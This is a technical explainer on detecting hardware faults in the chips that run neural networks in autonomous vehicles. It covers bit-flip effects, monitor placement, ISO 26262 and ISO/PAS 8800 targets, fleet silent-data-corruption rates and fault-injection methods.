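# Monitoring machine-learning-based autonomous systems for faults in their computing hardware

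## How hardware faults reach a neural network, and where monitors can stand

Neural networks in cars, drones and robots run on computer chips, which sometimes fail. A stray particle can flip a stored bit, and a worn circuit can multiply two numbers incorrectly. Engineers therefore add monitors, components that check the running system for signs of faults so that the system can repair the damage or stop safely. Faults are harder to detect in neural networks than in most software, because a network turns almost any numbers into an answer of the usual form. An object detector with a corrupted parameter still returns boxes and labels, but they may be wrong, and no error message appears.

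### The JetBlue upset of 30 October 2025

A recent airliner incident shows that a few corrupted bits can have serious consequences, although it involved no machine learning. On 30 October 2025 JetBlue Flight 1230, an Airbus A320 bound from Cancún to Newark, was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet in smooth, clear air when its nose dropped without a command from the crew. The French accident investigation bureau's notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, reports that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. JetBlue's fault report, which AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reproduces, traced the movement to one of the aircraft's two elevator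 aileron computers (ELACs), which control pitch and roll using conventional software.

On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". Its notice to airlines traced the weakness to one type of ELAC running one software version, L104. European and US regulators ordered airlines the same day to replace or modify the affected units before the aircraft carried passengers again. For most aircraft, this meant returning to the previous version, L103+. About 6,000 aircraft potentially needed the change, and Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 still needed it by 1 December. The US order, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), estimates three hours of labour for each of about 550 American aircraft. The European order now in force, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026),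 dated July 2026, keeps the ban on L104. It gives the worst case as an elevator movement that exceeds what the aircraft's structure can bear.

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which leads the investigation, published its preliminary report in January 2026. The report's narrative, as reproduced in NTSB Reports (2025), cites an early Airbus assessment that identified "a concern with ELAC software design" as a possible contributing factor, but the narrative does not mention radiation.

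Specialists doubted the solar explanation from the start, because the Sun was quiet that day. Keith Ryden and Clive Dyer, in the University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025), called Airbus's wording "somewhat puzzling" because the aircraft would have met only the normal radiation for its altitude. Radiation did increase greatly on 11 November, but that was nearly two weeks later. But *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian solar data centre SIDC, reports that Airbus tested many scenarios on a simulator coupled to real aircraft computers and ruled out all but a single event upset, in which one energetic particle flips a bit. Cosmic rays from outside the solar system arrive all the time and can do this without a solar storm. SIDC thinks one of them was the more likely trigger.

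It is also odd that older software would fix a hardware disturbance. Matthew Owens, a space physicist at the University of Reading, told Astronomy (*Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?*, 2025) that an update could hardly change how particles interact with a chip, so the older version presumably keeps the resulting glitch from becoming serious. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026), the safety engineer Dewi Daniels offers a more specific explanation, presented as a guess. Daniels suspects that L104 introduced a function that the other computer channels did not cross-check, and that the software lacked safeguards such as spare copies of critical data. The investigation was still open when Daniels wrote in May 2026. If the guess is right, particles had probably been flipping bits in these computers for years while the earlier software kept the errors from causing serious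 problems, and the missing check would explain more than the particle does.

### From fault to failure

The standard vocabulary for such events comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues. A *fault*, such as a particle strike or a broken circuit, is the cause of an error. An *error* is the wrong value that the fault leaves in the system's state. *Dependability and its Threats*, by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, defines a *failure* as the event in which "the delivered service deviates from correct service".

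None of these steps is certain to lead to the next. A circuit stuck at 1 produces no error while the correct value there is 1. An error may also disappear because the program overwrites the wrong value or because later arithmetic makes it irrelevant. If an error does cause a failure, the chain can start again in the next component. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* presents this as a loop in which the failure of one part causes a fault in another. For example, when a detector misses a pedestrian, its failure is a fault in the input to the software that plans the car's path.

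Engineers sort hardware faults by how long they last. A transient fault, or soft error, is a brief disturbance that changes a value and leaves the hardware undamaged. A permanent fault is lasting damage, which test engineers often model as a bit stuck at 0 or 1. An intermittent fault comes and goes at the same spot, such as in a weak circuit that gives wrong results only when the chip is hot or its supply voltage dips.

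Transient faults are hard to investigate because the hardware works perfectly afterwards. This is why there is still some disagreement about what made Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, pitch down violently in 2008. SIDC reports that Australian investigators considered a single event upset extremely unlikely, while Astronomy reports that they left open the possibility of a flipped bit. Such flips are not always rare. According to radiation experts cited by SIDC, upsets in aircraft memory could reach about 60 per hour per gigabyte in the storm of November 2025. A network with 25 million 32-bit parameters fills a tenth of a gigabyte, so at that rate it would have about six flips an hour in unprotected memory.

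A fault's effect on a neural network also depends on which number it corrupts. The network holds a fixed set of weights, the parameters it learned in training, and on each run it computes a new set of activations, the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer. A corrupted activation affects only the current run, so in a car that processes 30 camera frames a second, the error is gone by the next frame. An error in a weight affects every run until the system reloads the weights. A transient fault, such as one caused by a particle strike, can therefore leave a weight wrong for the rest of the drive. Permanent damage in a multiplier can corrupt many activations on every run even though the stored weights remain correct.

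### What one flipped bit does to a number

Many networks store their numbers in 32-bit floating point, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign *s*, eight bits hold the exponent *E*, and 23 bits hold the mantissa *f*, the fraction after the leading 1. For ordinary values the number is

(−1)^*s* × 2^(*E* − 127) × (1 + *f*).

The number 0.5 equals 2^−1, so its exponent field holds 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top bit gives 11111110, or 254, and the value becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping the same bit in 1.0 changes the exponent field from 01111111 to 11111111, which the format reserves for special values. Because the mantissa of 1.0 is zero, the result is infinity.

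| Flipped bit | 0.5 becomes | 1.0 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 | infinity |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Top mantissa bit | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | about 0.50000006 | about 1.0000001 |

The harm from a bit flip depends heavily on which bit flips. Every number smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in the top exponent bit, and most trained weights are well below 2, so a flip there nearly always makes a weight enormous. The same flip shrinks numbers of 2 or more in magnitude, and 2.0 becomes exactly zero. A flip in the lowest mantissa bit changes the value by about one part in ten million, which almost never has a noticeable effect on the network's output.

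The consequences of a fault depend on whether it is detected. Suppose the weight that became 1.7 × 10^38 is in an object detector. It is still a valid number, so the processor multiplies with it and raises no error. The huge product may outweigh every other value in its layer, and the detector may then wrongly report an empty road. This is *silent data corruption* (SDC), a wrong output with no error signal. If the weight is instead multiplied by an activation of zero, the product is zero and the fault has no effect on that run.

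Infinity times zero, or infinity minus infinity, has no defined value, so the processor returns a special pattern called "not a number" (NaN). Software that tests for this pattern can detect that something has gone wrong, even though it cannot recover the right value on the spot. Engineers call this a *detected uncorrectable error* (DUE). A crash also counts as a DUE. For safety, a DUE is usually better than an undetected error, because the system can still respond.

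This fault is easy to detect, but only if the software explicitly checks for NaN. By default the processor goes on computing with NaN as with any other value, and every test of whether NaN exceeds a threshold is false. An object detector that keeps only objects with a confidence above 0.5 will therefore drop an object whose confidence is NaN, and without an explicit check the fault silently corrupts the output.

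### Where a monitor can stand

An autonomous vehicle usually divides its work into perception, planning and control. Perception, which uses many of the vehicle's neural networks, turns camera images and the returns from radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Planning predicts how those objects will move and chooses a path. Control converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands many times a second. A fault can enter at any of these stages or in the operating system beneath them. Later stages can sometimes correct earlier errors. For example, tracking software can use previous frames to bridge one missed detection of a pedestrian, but it cannot do so for long if a weight fault hides the pedestrian in every frame.

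Monitors can be placed at three levels along this route: the chip, the computing platform that runs the software, and the application. The weight's jump from 0.5 to 1.7 × 10^38 appears differently at each level.

In the chip, error-correcting code (ECC) memory may catch the flip before the network reads the weight. The memory stores extra check bits beside the data and uses them to repair or report a flipped bit. Chips also carry sensors for the conditions that make circuits fail. Semiconductor Engineering's *Designing Resilient Electronics* reports that recent designs typically include tens of temperature and voltage sensors. Monitors at this level are fast and can often locate the fault, but each covers only its own circuits. As Daniels points out, ECC memory does not help when the particle hits the processor's registers or cache. The chip also has no information about what a number is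 for, so a flip in a top exponent bit and a harmless one in the lowest mantissa bit produce the same report.

The platform level comprises the operating system and the supervising software around the network. Monitors here can detect a process that has crashed, hung or missed its deadline. They can also recompute a checksum, a short number derived from a block of data, over the stored weights and compare it with the value recorded when the system loaded them. The next check would expose the corrupted weight but not a corrupted activation, because activations change on every run and have no recorded value for comparison. Timing gives little help with either fault, since a network normally performs the same multiplications whether its numbers are right or wrong, and so can deliver a wrong answer on time.

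Monitors in the application check the network's internal values, its outputs, or the vehicle's behaviour. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes a range of them, from comparing distances measured by lidar and a stereo camera to checking full sets of constraints such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal model of safe driving. Only monitors at this level can determine whether a fault matters to the task, but they are also the last to detect it. They cannot detect a corrupted weight until an input makes it change a value they monitor, and by then the car may have little time left to respond.

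An alarm at this level gives little information about its cause. A platform fault corrupts the computation, whereas an unusual input, such as a kind of vehicle absent from the training data, can produce a wrong answer on working hardware. An attacker can corrupt the computation or manipulate the input, but does so deliberately to cause harm, so Shafique, Naseer and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Machine Learning Systems*, treat attacks as security problems and faults without an attacker as reliability problems.

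A monitor at any level observes the running system, compares what it observes with what is expected, and reacts when the two differ.

| Level | Monitor | Observation | Expectation | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | ECC memory | Stored data and check bits | The two are consistent | Repair the bit or report the error |
| Platform | Watchdog timer | Regular signal from the software | It arrives before a deadline | Restart the software |
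| Application | Sensor comparison | Distances from lidar and stereo camera | They agree within a tolerance | Slow down or stop |

Daniels gives an example from the landing-gear software of the Airbus A380, which Daniels worked on in the early 2000s. The main defence was redundant computers, but the European regulator also wanted protection in the software. The developers kept three copies of every critical value, one of them with all its bits inverted. The software compared the copies, and if one disagreed, it restored that copy from one of the others and logged the event in non-volatile memory.

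That monitor compared three copies of one number, which must agree exactly, so any mismatch means corruption. A network's output cannot be checked this strictly, because nobody can specify in advance the exact boxes a detector should draw on an unfamiliar street. Its monitors have to rely on plausible ranges, statistics from earlier runs or a second sensor. These looser checks will sometimes raise an alarm on healthy hardware, and they will miss wrong answers that look reasonable.

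## Setting the fault model and the safety target

Every monitor misses some faults, so an engineer has to decide how many misses are acceptable. That depends on which faults the hardware is likely to suffer, how often they occur, and how often the vehicle may fail because of them. Engineers call the list of faults they design for the *fault model*. If the list is wrong, a monitor can do well in tests and still miss faults that occur in real chips.

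### Which faults to design for

The simplest fault model, a single flipped bit in memory, suits faults caused by particle strikes. In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) flipped randomly chosen bits in the weights and activations of three image classifiers. Each weight fault persisted while the network processed 1,000 images, and each activation fault lasted for one image. They concentrated on the sign and exponent bits because they had seen no relevant effect from flips in the mantissa.

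Injecting only single-bit flips is the wrong test for memory with ECC, because ECC corrects them. The faults it leaves uncorrected are mostly those that affect several bits of the same word. Geissler and colleagues point out that designers often limit ECC to selected memory blocks because it takes up chip area and requires computation. The first task is therefore to find out which memories have it.

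Faults in the arithmetic and control circuits produce a different pattern of errors. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated stuck-at faults in the individual logic gates of a data-centre GPU while it ran 63 small test programs. About 51% of the corrupted results became zero, often because a control fault prevented a calculation. Another 48% were wrong but ordinary numbers. Only 1% were NaN or infinity, so a check for those values would have missed almost all the corrupted numbers. Fewer than 40% of the bit-flip corruptions involved a single bit, and exponent bits flipped least often. The errors also recurred at regular intervals in memory, probably because many parallel calculations share the same circuits.

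Random single-bit flips are therefore a poor substitute for permanent damage, which can corrupt many numbers at once. But Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, call the stuck-at model "grossly inaccurate" as a description of real defects. Tung and colleagues chose it partly because commercial simulators generally do not support more realistic models. They also argue that the wiring of the logic affects the error pattern more than the type of defect does. That is plausible for a clean break in a circuit, but less so for intermittent faults.

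Timing errors often come and go in this way. A circuit has to finish each calculation before the next tick of the chip's clock. Low supply voltage and ageing slow the circuit down, and if the result arrives late, the chip stores a wrong value. Whether this happens can depend on the temperature and on the numbers in the calculation, since some inputs use slower paths through the circuit. Such faults are hard to reproduce. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran the same small training job 50 times with identical settings on a GPU known to corrupt data, and only one run went wrong.

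Manufacturing defects can behave like stuck bits or timing errors. Factory tests should remove the affected chips, but some pass, and engineers call these *test escapes*. Mitra and colleagues also count chips that work when new but deteriorate early in life.

| Fault | How long it lasts | How to imitate it in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Particle strike, memory without ECC | Until the system overwrites the value | Flip one random bit |
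| Particle strike, memory with ECC | Until the system overwrites the value | Flip several bits in one word |
| Stuck-at fault in logic | Permanently | Zero or alter a regular pattern of results on every run |
| Timing error from low voltage or ageing | Comes and goes | Alter several bits, only on some runs and inputs |

### How often faults occur

Engineers express fault rates in FIT, the number of failures expected in a billion hours of operation. A chip with 1,000 FIT fails on average once in a million hours, or about 114 years. In a fleet of a million cars that each drive one hour a day, 1,000 FIT per car means an average of one failure a day.

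The best recent evidence on silent data corruption comes from data centres, and it suggests that defective chips are a bigger cause than particle strikes. Mitra and colleagues report that about 5,000 in every million chips in Google's fleet prove defective during their lifetime, against an industry target of 100 to 500. About 1,000 per million corrupt data silently. Across 11 computing platforms the count ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million, with no clear improvement in newer generations. Meta (2025) reports a similar rate, about one silent-corruption fault per thousand devices, compared with a historical rate of one per million for soft-error bit flips. Electronic Design's *How Multi-Stage Detection Prevents Silent Data Corruption in AI Processors* gives a lower figure for Alibaba, 361 defective parts per million.

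These figures are shares of chips, but a safety calculation needs rates per hour. In Google's tests of processors known to corrupt data, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of testing, or about one every 51 days. If one chip in a thousand behaves like this, the fleet averages roughly 820 FIT per chip. This estimate is crude because it treats a median as a mean.

Incident rates in two training fleets are of the same order of magnitude. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Meta's training of the language model Llama 3, in which silent corruption caused six interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of 16,000 GPUs, or about 290 per billion GPU-hours. Lei and colleagues found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, or about 510 per billion.

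| Fleet | What the engineers counted | Approximate events per billion chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Wrong outputs in tests, averaged over all chips | 820 |
| Meta | Interrupted training jobs | 290 |
| ByteDance | Confirmed incidents | 510 |

The three figures agree less closely than they appear to, because one counts wrong test outputs, one stopped jobs and one confirmed incidents. All three are also likely to be too low. Only three of the 18 ByteDance incidents caused a visible training failure, and a fleet without special checks would probably have missed the rest. Better tests also keep finding more bad chips. Semiconductor Engineering's *Detecting Defect-Induced Silent Data Corruptions in CPUs* (2026) reports that, in trials on over 3,000 servers, Stanford and Google researchers detected 39% more defective machines than the same test programs did with their built-in checks. The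 problem is not confined to one supplier. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) includes silent corruption among the faults that Meta had to resolve when it began training on AMD GPUs, but gives no rate.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Mitra and colleagues blame manufacturing defects, including those that take time to show, and do not think end-of-life ageing explains the early failures. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance and concluded that wear was responsible. Only a quarter of the cases appeared in tests before deployment, while 40% surfaced around a year after deployment. The GPU vendor's analysis suggested that heavy use had gradually changed the circuits' resistance. The dates alone fit either wear or a weak spot present from the start, and it is hard to separate the two with only 23 GPUs.

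### How far the rates carry over to vehicles

None of these studies covered vehicles. But a defect that leaves the factory stays in the chip wherever the chip is used, and Google found such defects in chips from several vendors, made with processes from 22 down to 5 nanometres. Car makers use chips from the same range of processes. Suppliers usually test automotive chips more thoroughly and build more self-checks into them, so fewer defects should get through, but we don't know how many fewer without data from vehicle fleets.

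Ageing depends on operating hours. A data-centre GPU that runs continuously for a year accumulates 8,760 hours. A private car driven one hour a day would take 24 years to reach that total, and a robotaxi working 16 hours a day would take 18 months. If Zheng and colleagues are right about wear, their results are much more relevant to robotaxis than to family cars.

Operating conditions could instead raise the rate. Some defects cause errors only at particular combinations of voltage, temperature and clock speed. A data centre keeps its temperature fairly steady, but a car may have to run in both deep frost and summer heat.

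Vehicles also have fewer ways to find a bad chip. ByteDance compares suspect GPUs with healthy ones running the same calculation, but a car may have no second computer to compare against. Lei and colleagues describe a GPU that passed every offline test after a reboot and corrupted data again a month later. A car restarts before almost every trip, so a clean start-up test is weak evidence that an earlier fault has gone.

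The fleet figures are a good reason to include permanent and intermittent computing faults in a vehicle's fault model, but they are not good enough to use as its expected failure rate. An engineer can use a few hundred FIT per chip as a pessimistic case and check whether the design tolerates that rate.

### The ISO 26262 hardware targets

Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, engineers first identify hazards, such as unintended braking at speed, and write a safety goal to prevent each one. They then assign each goal a level from ASIL A to ASIL D based on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily people could avoid the harm. For the higher levels, the standard sets three numerical targets for random hardware failures.

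The *single-point fault metric* concerns faults that can violate the safety goal on their own. Some occur in parts with no protection, and others get past a protection that covers only part of the risk. If λ is the total failure rate of the safety-related hardware and λ_dangerous is the combined rate of these two groups, then

single-point fault metric = 1 − λ_dangerous / λ.

The *latent fault metric* concerns faults that do no harm until a second one occurs. Suppose the circuit that checks ECC memory breaks. The stored data are still correct, so the car drives normally, but the next bit flip will go unrepaired. If λ_latent is the rate of such hidden faults, then

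latent fault metric = 1 − λ_latent / (λ − λ_dangerous).

A broken monitor is also a latent fault, which is why the monitors themselves need testing.

Both metrics are proportions, so a system with a lot of unreliable hardware could score well and still fail often. The third target, the *probabilistic metric for random hardware failures* (PMHF), therefore limits the average rate, over the vehicle's life, at which hardware failures violate the safety goal.

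| Target | ASIL B | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | At least 90% | At least 99% |
| Latent fault metric | At least 60% | At least 90% |
| PMHF | Below 10^−7 per hour (100 FIT) | Below 10^−8 per hour (10 FIT) |

For ASIL B these values are recommendations. Secondary sources sometimes misstate them. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) gives 10^−6 per hour for ASIL B, which is ten times too lenient. Its value for ASIL D matches the standard.

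The ASIL D target of 10 FIT covers all the hardware behind one safety goal, including sensors, computers and actuators. A single chip with several hundred FIT of silent corruption, as in the data-centre fleets, would far exceed it unless other parts of the system caught or tolerated nearly all the errors. An average rate also hides how unevenly defects are spread, since most cars would have a sound chip but one in a thousand might have a chip that miscalculates every few weeks of operation.

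### The time available to react

A monitor has to raise its alarm early enough to prevent harm. ISO 26262 defines the *fault-tolerant time interval* as the shortest time between a fault and a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. Detection and reaction together must take no longer than this interval. Its length depends on the hazard, so a fault that turns the steering wheel at motorway speed leaves much less time than one that hides a distant parked car.

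Suppose the interval for a missed obstacle is 500 milliseconds and the car needs 300 milliseconds to begin a safe response. The monitor then has 200 milliseconds to detect the fault, which is six frames for a camera running at 30 frames per second. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 5.6 metres in that time.

Many data-centre methods are far too slow for this. Meta's Fleetscanner, for example, takes 45 to 60 days to test the whole fleet. Periodic tests can still be useful in a car for finding latent faults, because those faults do no harm until something else fails. But the tests cannot be the main defence against a corrupted detector.

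### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

*Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) explains which safety problems each of three documents covers. ISO 26262, which was not designed for machine learning, covers malfunctions, including faults in the hardware that runs a neural network. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a camera performing badly in fog. ISO/PAS 8800 covers problems specific to AI, such as gaps in the training data.

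ISO/PAS 8800 also partly covers hardware faults, since its scope includes "random hardware errors of AI elements" (ISO, 2024). Its contents list shows sections on fault models, the role of quantitative targets, architectural measures, and safety measures and data collection during operation. Its main contribution here is to bring the hardware evidence into the same assurance argument as the evidence about data and training. Engineers still need ISO 26262 for the numerical hardware targets. That standard sets no failure-rate target for software, so the FIT budget applies to the chip and memory. The network matters because it determines how many chip and memory faults become dangerous.

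Both documents are under revision. The current hardware part of ISO 26262 is the second edition, ISO (2018). Voting on the draft of its replacement, ISO (2026), opened on 14 October 2026 and runs for 12 weeks. *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), from the consultancy Omnex, forecast the draft ballot for late 2027 and publication for the second quarter of 2028. Because the ballot opened a year earlier than that, the older forecast of publication in 2027, from UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), now looks more realistic. The draft exempts systems already in development when the new edition appears, so a project starting today would normally work to the 2018 text.

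ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, a type of document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO has listed it for revision since February 2026. In October 2026, ISO (2026) registered a project for the first part of a full ISO 8800 series, covering definitions and concepts. The project's scope refers only to "AI errors" and no longer mentions random hardware errors. Whether the series will cover these hardware errors therefore depends on definitions the committee has not yet published.

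### A risk formula and a safety case

The standards leave engineers to show how a particular monitor reduces risk. Geissler and colleagues do this with a formula that adds up the contributions of different fault types. For each fault type *i*,

P_loss(*i*) = P_failure(*i*) × [(1 − P_detection(*i*)) + (1 − P_mitigation(*i*))],

and the total is

Risk = Σ_*i* P_loss(*i*) × Severity(*i*).

P_failure is the chance that the fault occurs. The team treats it as a fixed property of the hardware because a monitor cannot change it. P_detection is the chance that the system detects the fault, and P_mitigation is the chance that it then prevents the harm. Severity separates serious mistakes from minor ones. For example, mistaking a car for a truck usually matters less than mistaking a pedestrian for background.

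The bracketed sum slightly overestimates the risk. A loss occurs if either detection or mitigation fails, and adding the two probabilities double-counts the cases in which both fail. With detection at 99% and mitigation at 95%, the sum is 6%, while the exact figure for independent failures is 5.95%. The error is negligible at such values, but for a system with no protection the sum is 2, which would make a loss twice as likely as a fault, an impossible result.

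The team builds a *safety case* on this formula, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Its top goal is that the system is sufficiently safe in the presence of soft errors. Three further goals support it:

- The system detects critical soft errors.
- It mitigates them.
- It does not make the remaining errors more severe.

The evidence comes from fault-injection tests of range supervision, a monitor that checks whether activations stay within their normal limits. The argument also depends on stated assumptions, which an assessor should examine most closely. The user must be able to say how often soft errors occur and what "sufficiently safe" means. The injected bit flips must resemble real faults. The number format must have eight exponent bits, which excludes the 8-bit integers common in vehicle chips. If the system detects an error it cannot repair,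 it must have a fallback or time to run the network again.

The fleet evidence casts doubt on two of these assumptions. Lei and colleagues traced all the incidents they detected to permanent faults, which a safety case for soft errors does not cover. A second run on the same chip may also repeat an error caused by a permanent fault, although Mitra and colleagues note that changes in the chip's internal state often make the two results differ. The safety case is still a good template, but a system exposed to permanent faults needs a separate term for them in the risk sum, with its own detection rate.

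### An illustrative budget for a camera detector

The following numbers are invented to show the method. A camera-based object detector runs at 30 frames per second, and its stored weights suffer faults at a rate of 2,000 FIT. Fault-injection tests show that 3% of these faults silently corrupt the output, which gives 2,000 × 0.03 = 60 FIT. The safety goal is ASIL D, with 10 FIT for all the hardware involved, and the engineer allots 1 FIT to this fault type. Monitors may therefore miss one corruption in 60, so the coverage they need is

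1 − 1/60 ≈ 98.3%.

In a fleet of a million cars, each driven one hour a day, 60 FIT means about 22 silent corruptions a year. At the 1 FIT allotment, there would be roughly one every three years.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Silent corruption before monitoring | Coverage needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 FIT | 98.3% |
| Weight faults at 200 FIT | 6 FIT | 83.3% |
| Weight faults at 20,000 FIT | 600 FIT | 99.8% |
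| 1% of faults corrupt silently | 20 FIT | 95.0% |
| 10% of faults corrupt silently | 200 FIT | 99.5% |
| Allotment of 10 FIT | 60 FIT | 83.3% |
| Allotment of 0.1 FIT | 60 FIT | 99.8% |
| ECC repairs 99% of weight faults | 0.6 FIT | None |
| Chip defects add 500 FIT of silent corruption | 560 FIT | 99.8% |
| 1% of safe responses fail | 60 FIT | 99.3% |

ECC makes the largest difference, but its row assumes that the faults ECC leaves uncorrected are no more harmful than the rest. Those faults are mostly multi-bit errors, so the assumption needs testing. If more than 5% of them corrupted the output, the detector would again exceed 1 FIT.

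The last row uses the formula of Geissler and colleagues. When 1% of safe responses fail, those failures use up 0.6 FIT of the allotment, leaving 0.4 FIT for missed detections. If 2% failed, they would use 1.2 FIT, and even a perfect monitor could not meet the target. Past a certain point, then, improving the response is more useful than improving the monitor.

A design can also meet one ISO 26262 metric while failing another. For the weight memory alone, the single-point fault metric is 97% with no monitor, if the 97% of faults that are absorbed count as safe. A monitor that caught two-thirds of the corruptions would raise the metric to the 99% required for ASIL D, but the undetected corruptions would still amount to 20 FIT, twice the limit for the entire safety goal.

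The frame rate affects how hard the coverage is to achieve, although it does not appear in the calculation. A weight fault persists, so the monitor has another chance to detect it in each frame. If the monitor caught the fault on half of all frames, independently each time, it would catch 98.4% of faults within the six frames available in the earlier example, just enough to meet the target. But because successive frames are similar, a monitor that misses a fault in one will often miss it in the next.

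More frames also mean more chances for a false alarm. At 30 frames per second, the monitor makes 108,000 checks an hour. If it raised a false alarm on one frame in a million, the driver would get one about every nine hours, while a silent corruption would occur in that car once in about 17 million hours.

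## Measuring how many faults the model absorbs by itself

The budget for the camera detector is based on the assumption that 3% of weight faults silently corrupt the output. Engineers measure this share by fault injection, in which they corrupt values on purpose and compare the result with a fault-free run. The share of faults that do no harm is the model's natural resilience. If the measurement were wrong and 6% of weight faults silently corrupted the output, the same hardware would produce 120 FIT of silent corruptions instead of 60, and monitors with 98.3% coverage would miss about 2 FIT, twice the allotment.

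The engineer first chooses the level at which to inject faults, then the fault sites, the number of injections and what counts as a failure.

### The level of injection

The most realistic test puts the chip in a particle beam. In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) exposed two generations of Nvidia GPUs to neutrons while the chips ran object detectors and an image classifier. The beam was so intense that the tests were equivalent to more than 380,000 years of normal operation. A beam reaches every circuit, including schedulers and other control logic that software tools cannot reach. But the engineer sees only the final output, so they cannot tell which circuit the particle hit.

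Simulating the chip's circuit description shows the whole path of an error, but it is extremely slow. *Thales* (Tyagi, Gan and colleagues, 2022) puts it at 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than running the network in software. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues cite an estimate of 480,000 hours, or 55 years, for one configuration of a matrix-multiplication test. The engineer also needs the chip's design, which GPU makers seldom publish.

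Injecting faults into machine instructions is a compromise. NVBitFI, a tool for Nvidia GPUs, alters the registers that an instruction uses while the program runs on a real chip, so it can corrupt memory addresses as well as data. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended the tool and tested six small language models. Their main experiments took about 1,750 GPU-hours. A single random bit flip led to a crash or a wrong output in 21.7% of runs. Crashes were far more common than silent corruption at nearly every bit position they tested, mostly because the flip caused an illegal memory access.

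The method that needs the fewest resources corrupts numbers inside the machine-learning framework, in the tensors (arrays of numbers) that hold the weights and activations. TensorFI does this in TensorFlow by replacing the network's operators with copies that can also inject faults. PyTorchFI attaches small functions called hooks to the layers of a PyTorch network. According to *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024), this lets the network run at its native speed. *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (2023) describes PyTorchALFI, which extends PyTorchFI for large test campaigns. None of these tools needs a particular chip, so engineers can use them before the hardware exists.

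| Level | What it captures | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle beam | Transient faults in every exposed circuit | Where the fault began | Beam time and a finished chip |
| Circuit description | The full path from circuit to output | Little, if the design is accurate | 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than software |
| Machine instruction | Wrong data, wrong addresses and crashes | Faults in hidden control circuits | Hundreds or thousands of GPU-hours |
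| Tensor value | Wrong weights and activations | Wrong addresses, most crashes, control faults | Close to normal running speed |

A tensor-level test suits weights in unprotected memory, because a flipped bit there is exactly what the tool imitates. For faults in the arithmetic and control circuits, the engineer needs lower-level evidence of what the corrupted values look like. *Resilience of Deep Learning applications* (2024), a review of 220 papers, found that higher-level studies sometimes don't connect the faults they inject to such evidence.

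### The fault sites

Every bit in an unprotected memory has roughly the same chance of a particle strike, so a layer with ten times as many weights should receive ten times as many injections. PyTorchALFI can allocate injections in proportion to layer size. It also generates the full list of faults before the run starts, which makes it easier to repeat the same faults later with a monitor switched on.

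Assuming that every value is equally likely to be faulty is wrong for faults inside the processor. Tyagi and colleagues studied bit flips in the processor's flip-flops, the one-bit cells that hold values during a calculation. Values in slow layers stay there longer, so particles have more time to hit them. In two small networks, values in the last layer were about a hundred times less likely to be faulty than values in earlier layers. Tensor-level tools also corrupt a weight for every multiplication that uses it, but the chip may use the corrupted copy in only a few multiplications before a fresh copy replaces it.

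The team therefore calculates the expected accuracy after a fault as

Σ_*j* *p*(*j*) × *A*(*j*),

where *p*(*j*) is the chance that the fault hits site *j* and *A*(*j*) is the network's accuracy when it does. With realistic values of *p*(*j*), which include the control circuits, networks lost far more accuracy than the usual equal weighting suggests.

The pattern of the error also affects how many faults the model absorbs. In the beam tests, a single particle usually corrupted several elements of a matrix product, because GPU threads run in groups of 32 that share control circuits. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues extended NVBitFI to imitate this by writing random values or zeros across a whole group. They compared a mixture of fault types with single-bit flips on YOLOv3, a widely used object detector. The mixture caused 3.53 times as many critical errors, meaning changes to the detected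 objects, in 16-bit arithmetic and 8.66 times as many in 32-bit arithmetic. Its results were also close to the beam results. The team injected faults only into video frames that had already produced critical errors in the beam, so the absolute rates may be too high for ordinary footage. The comparison between fault types is more reliable because they were all tested on the same frames.

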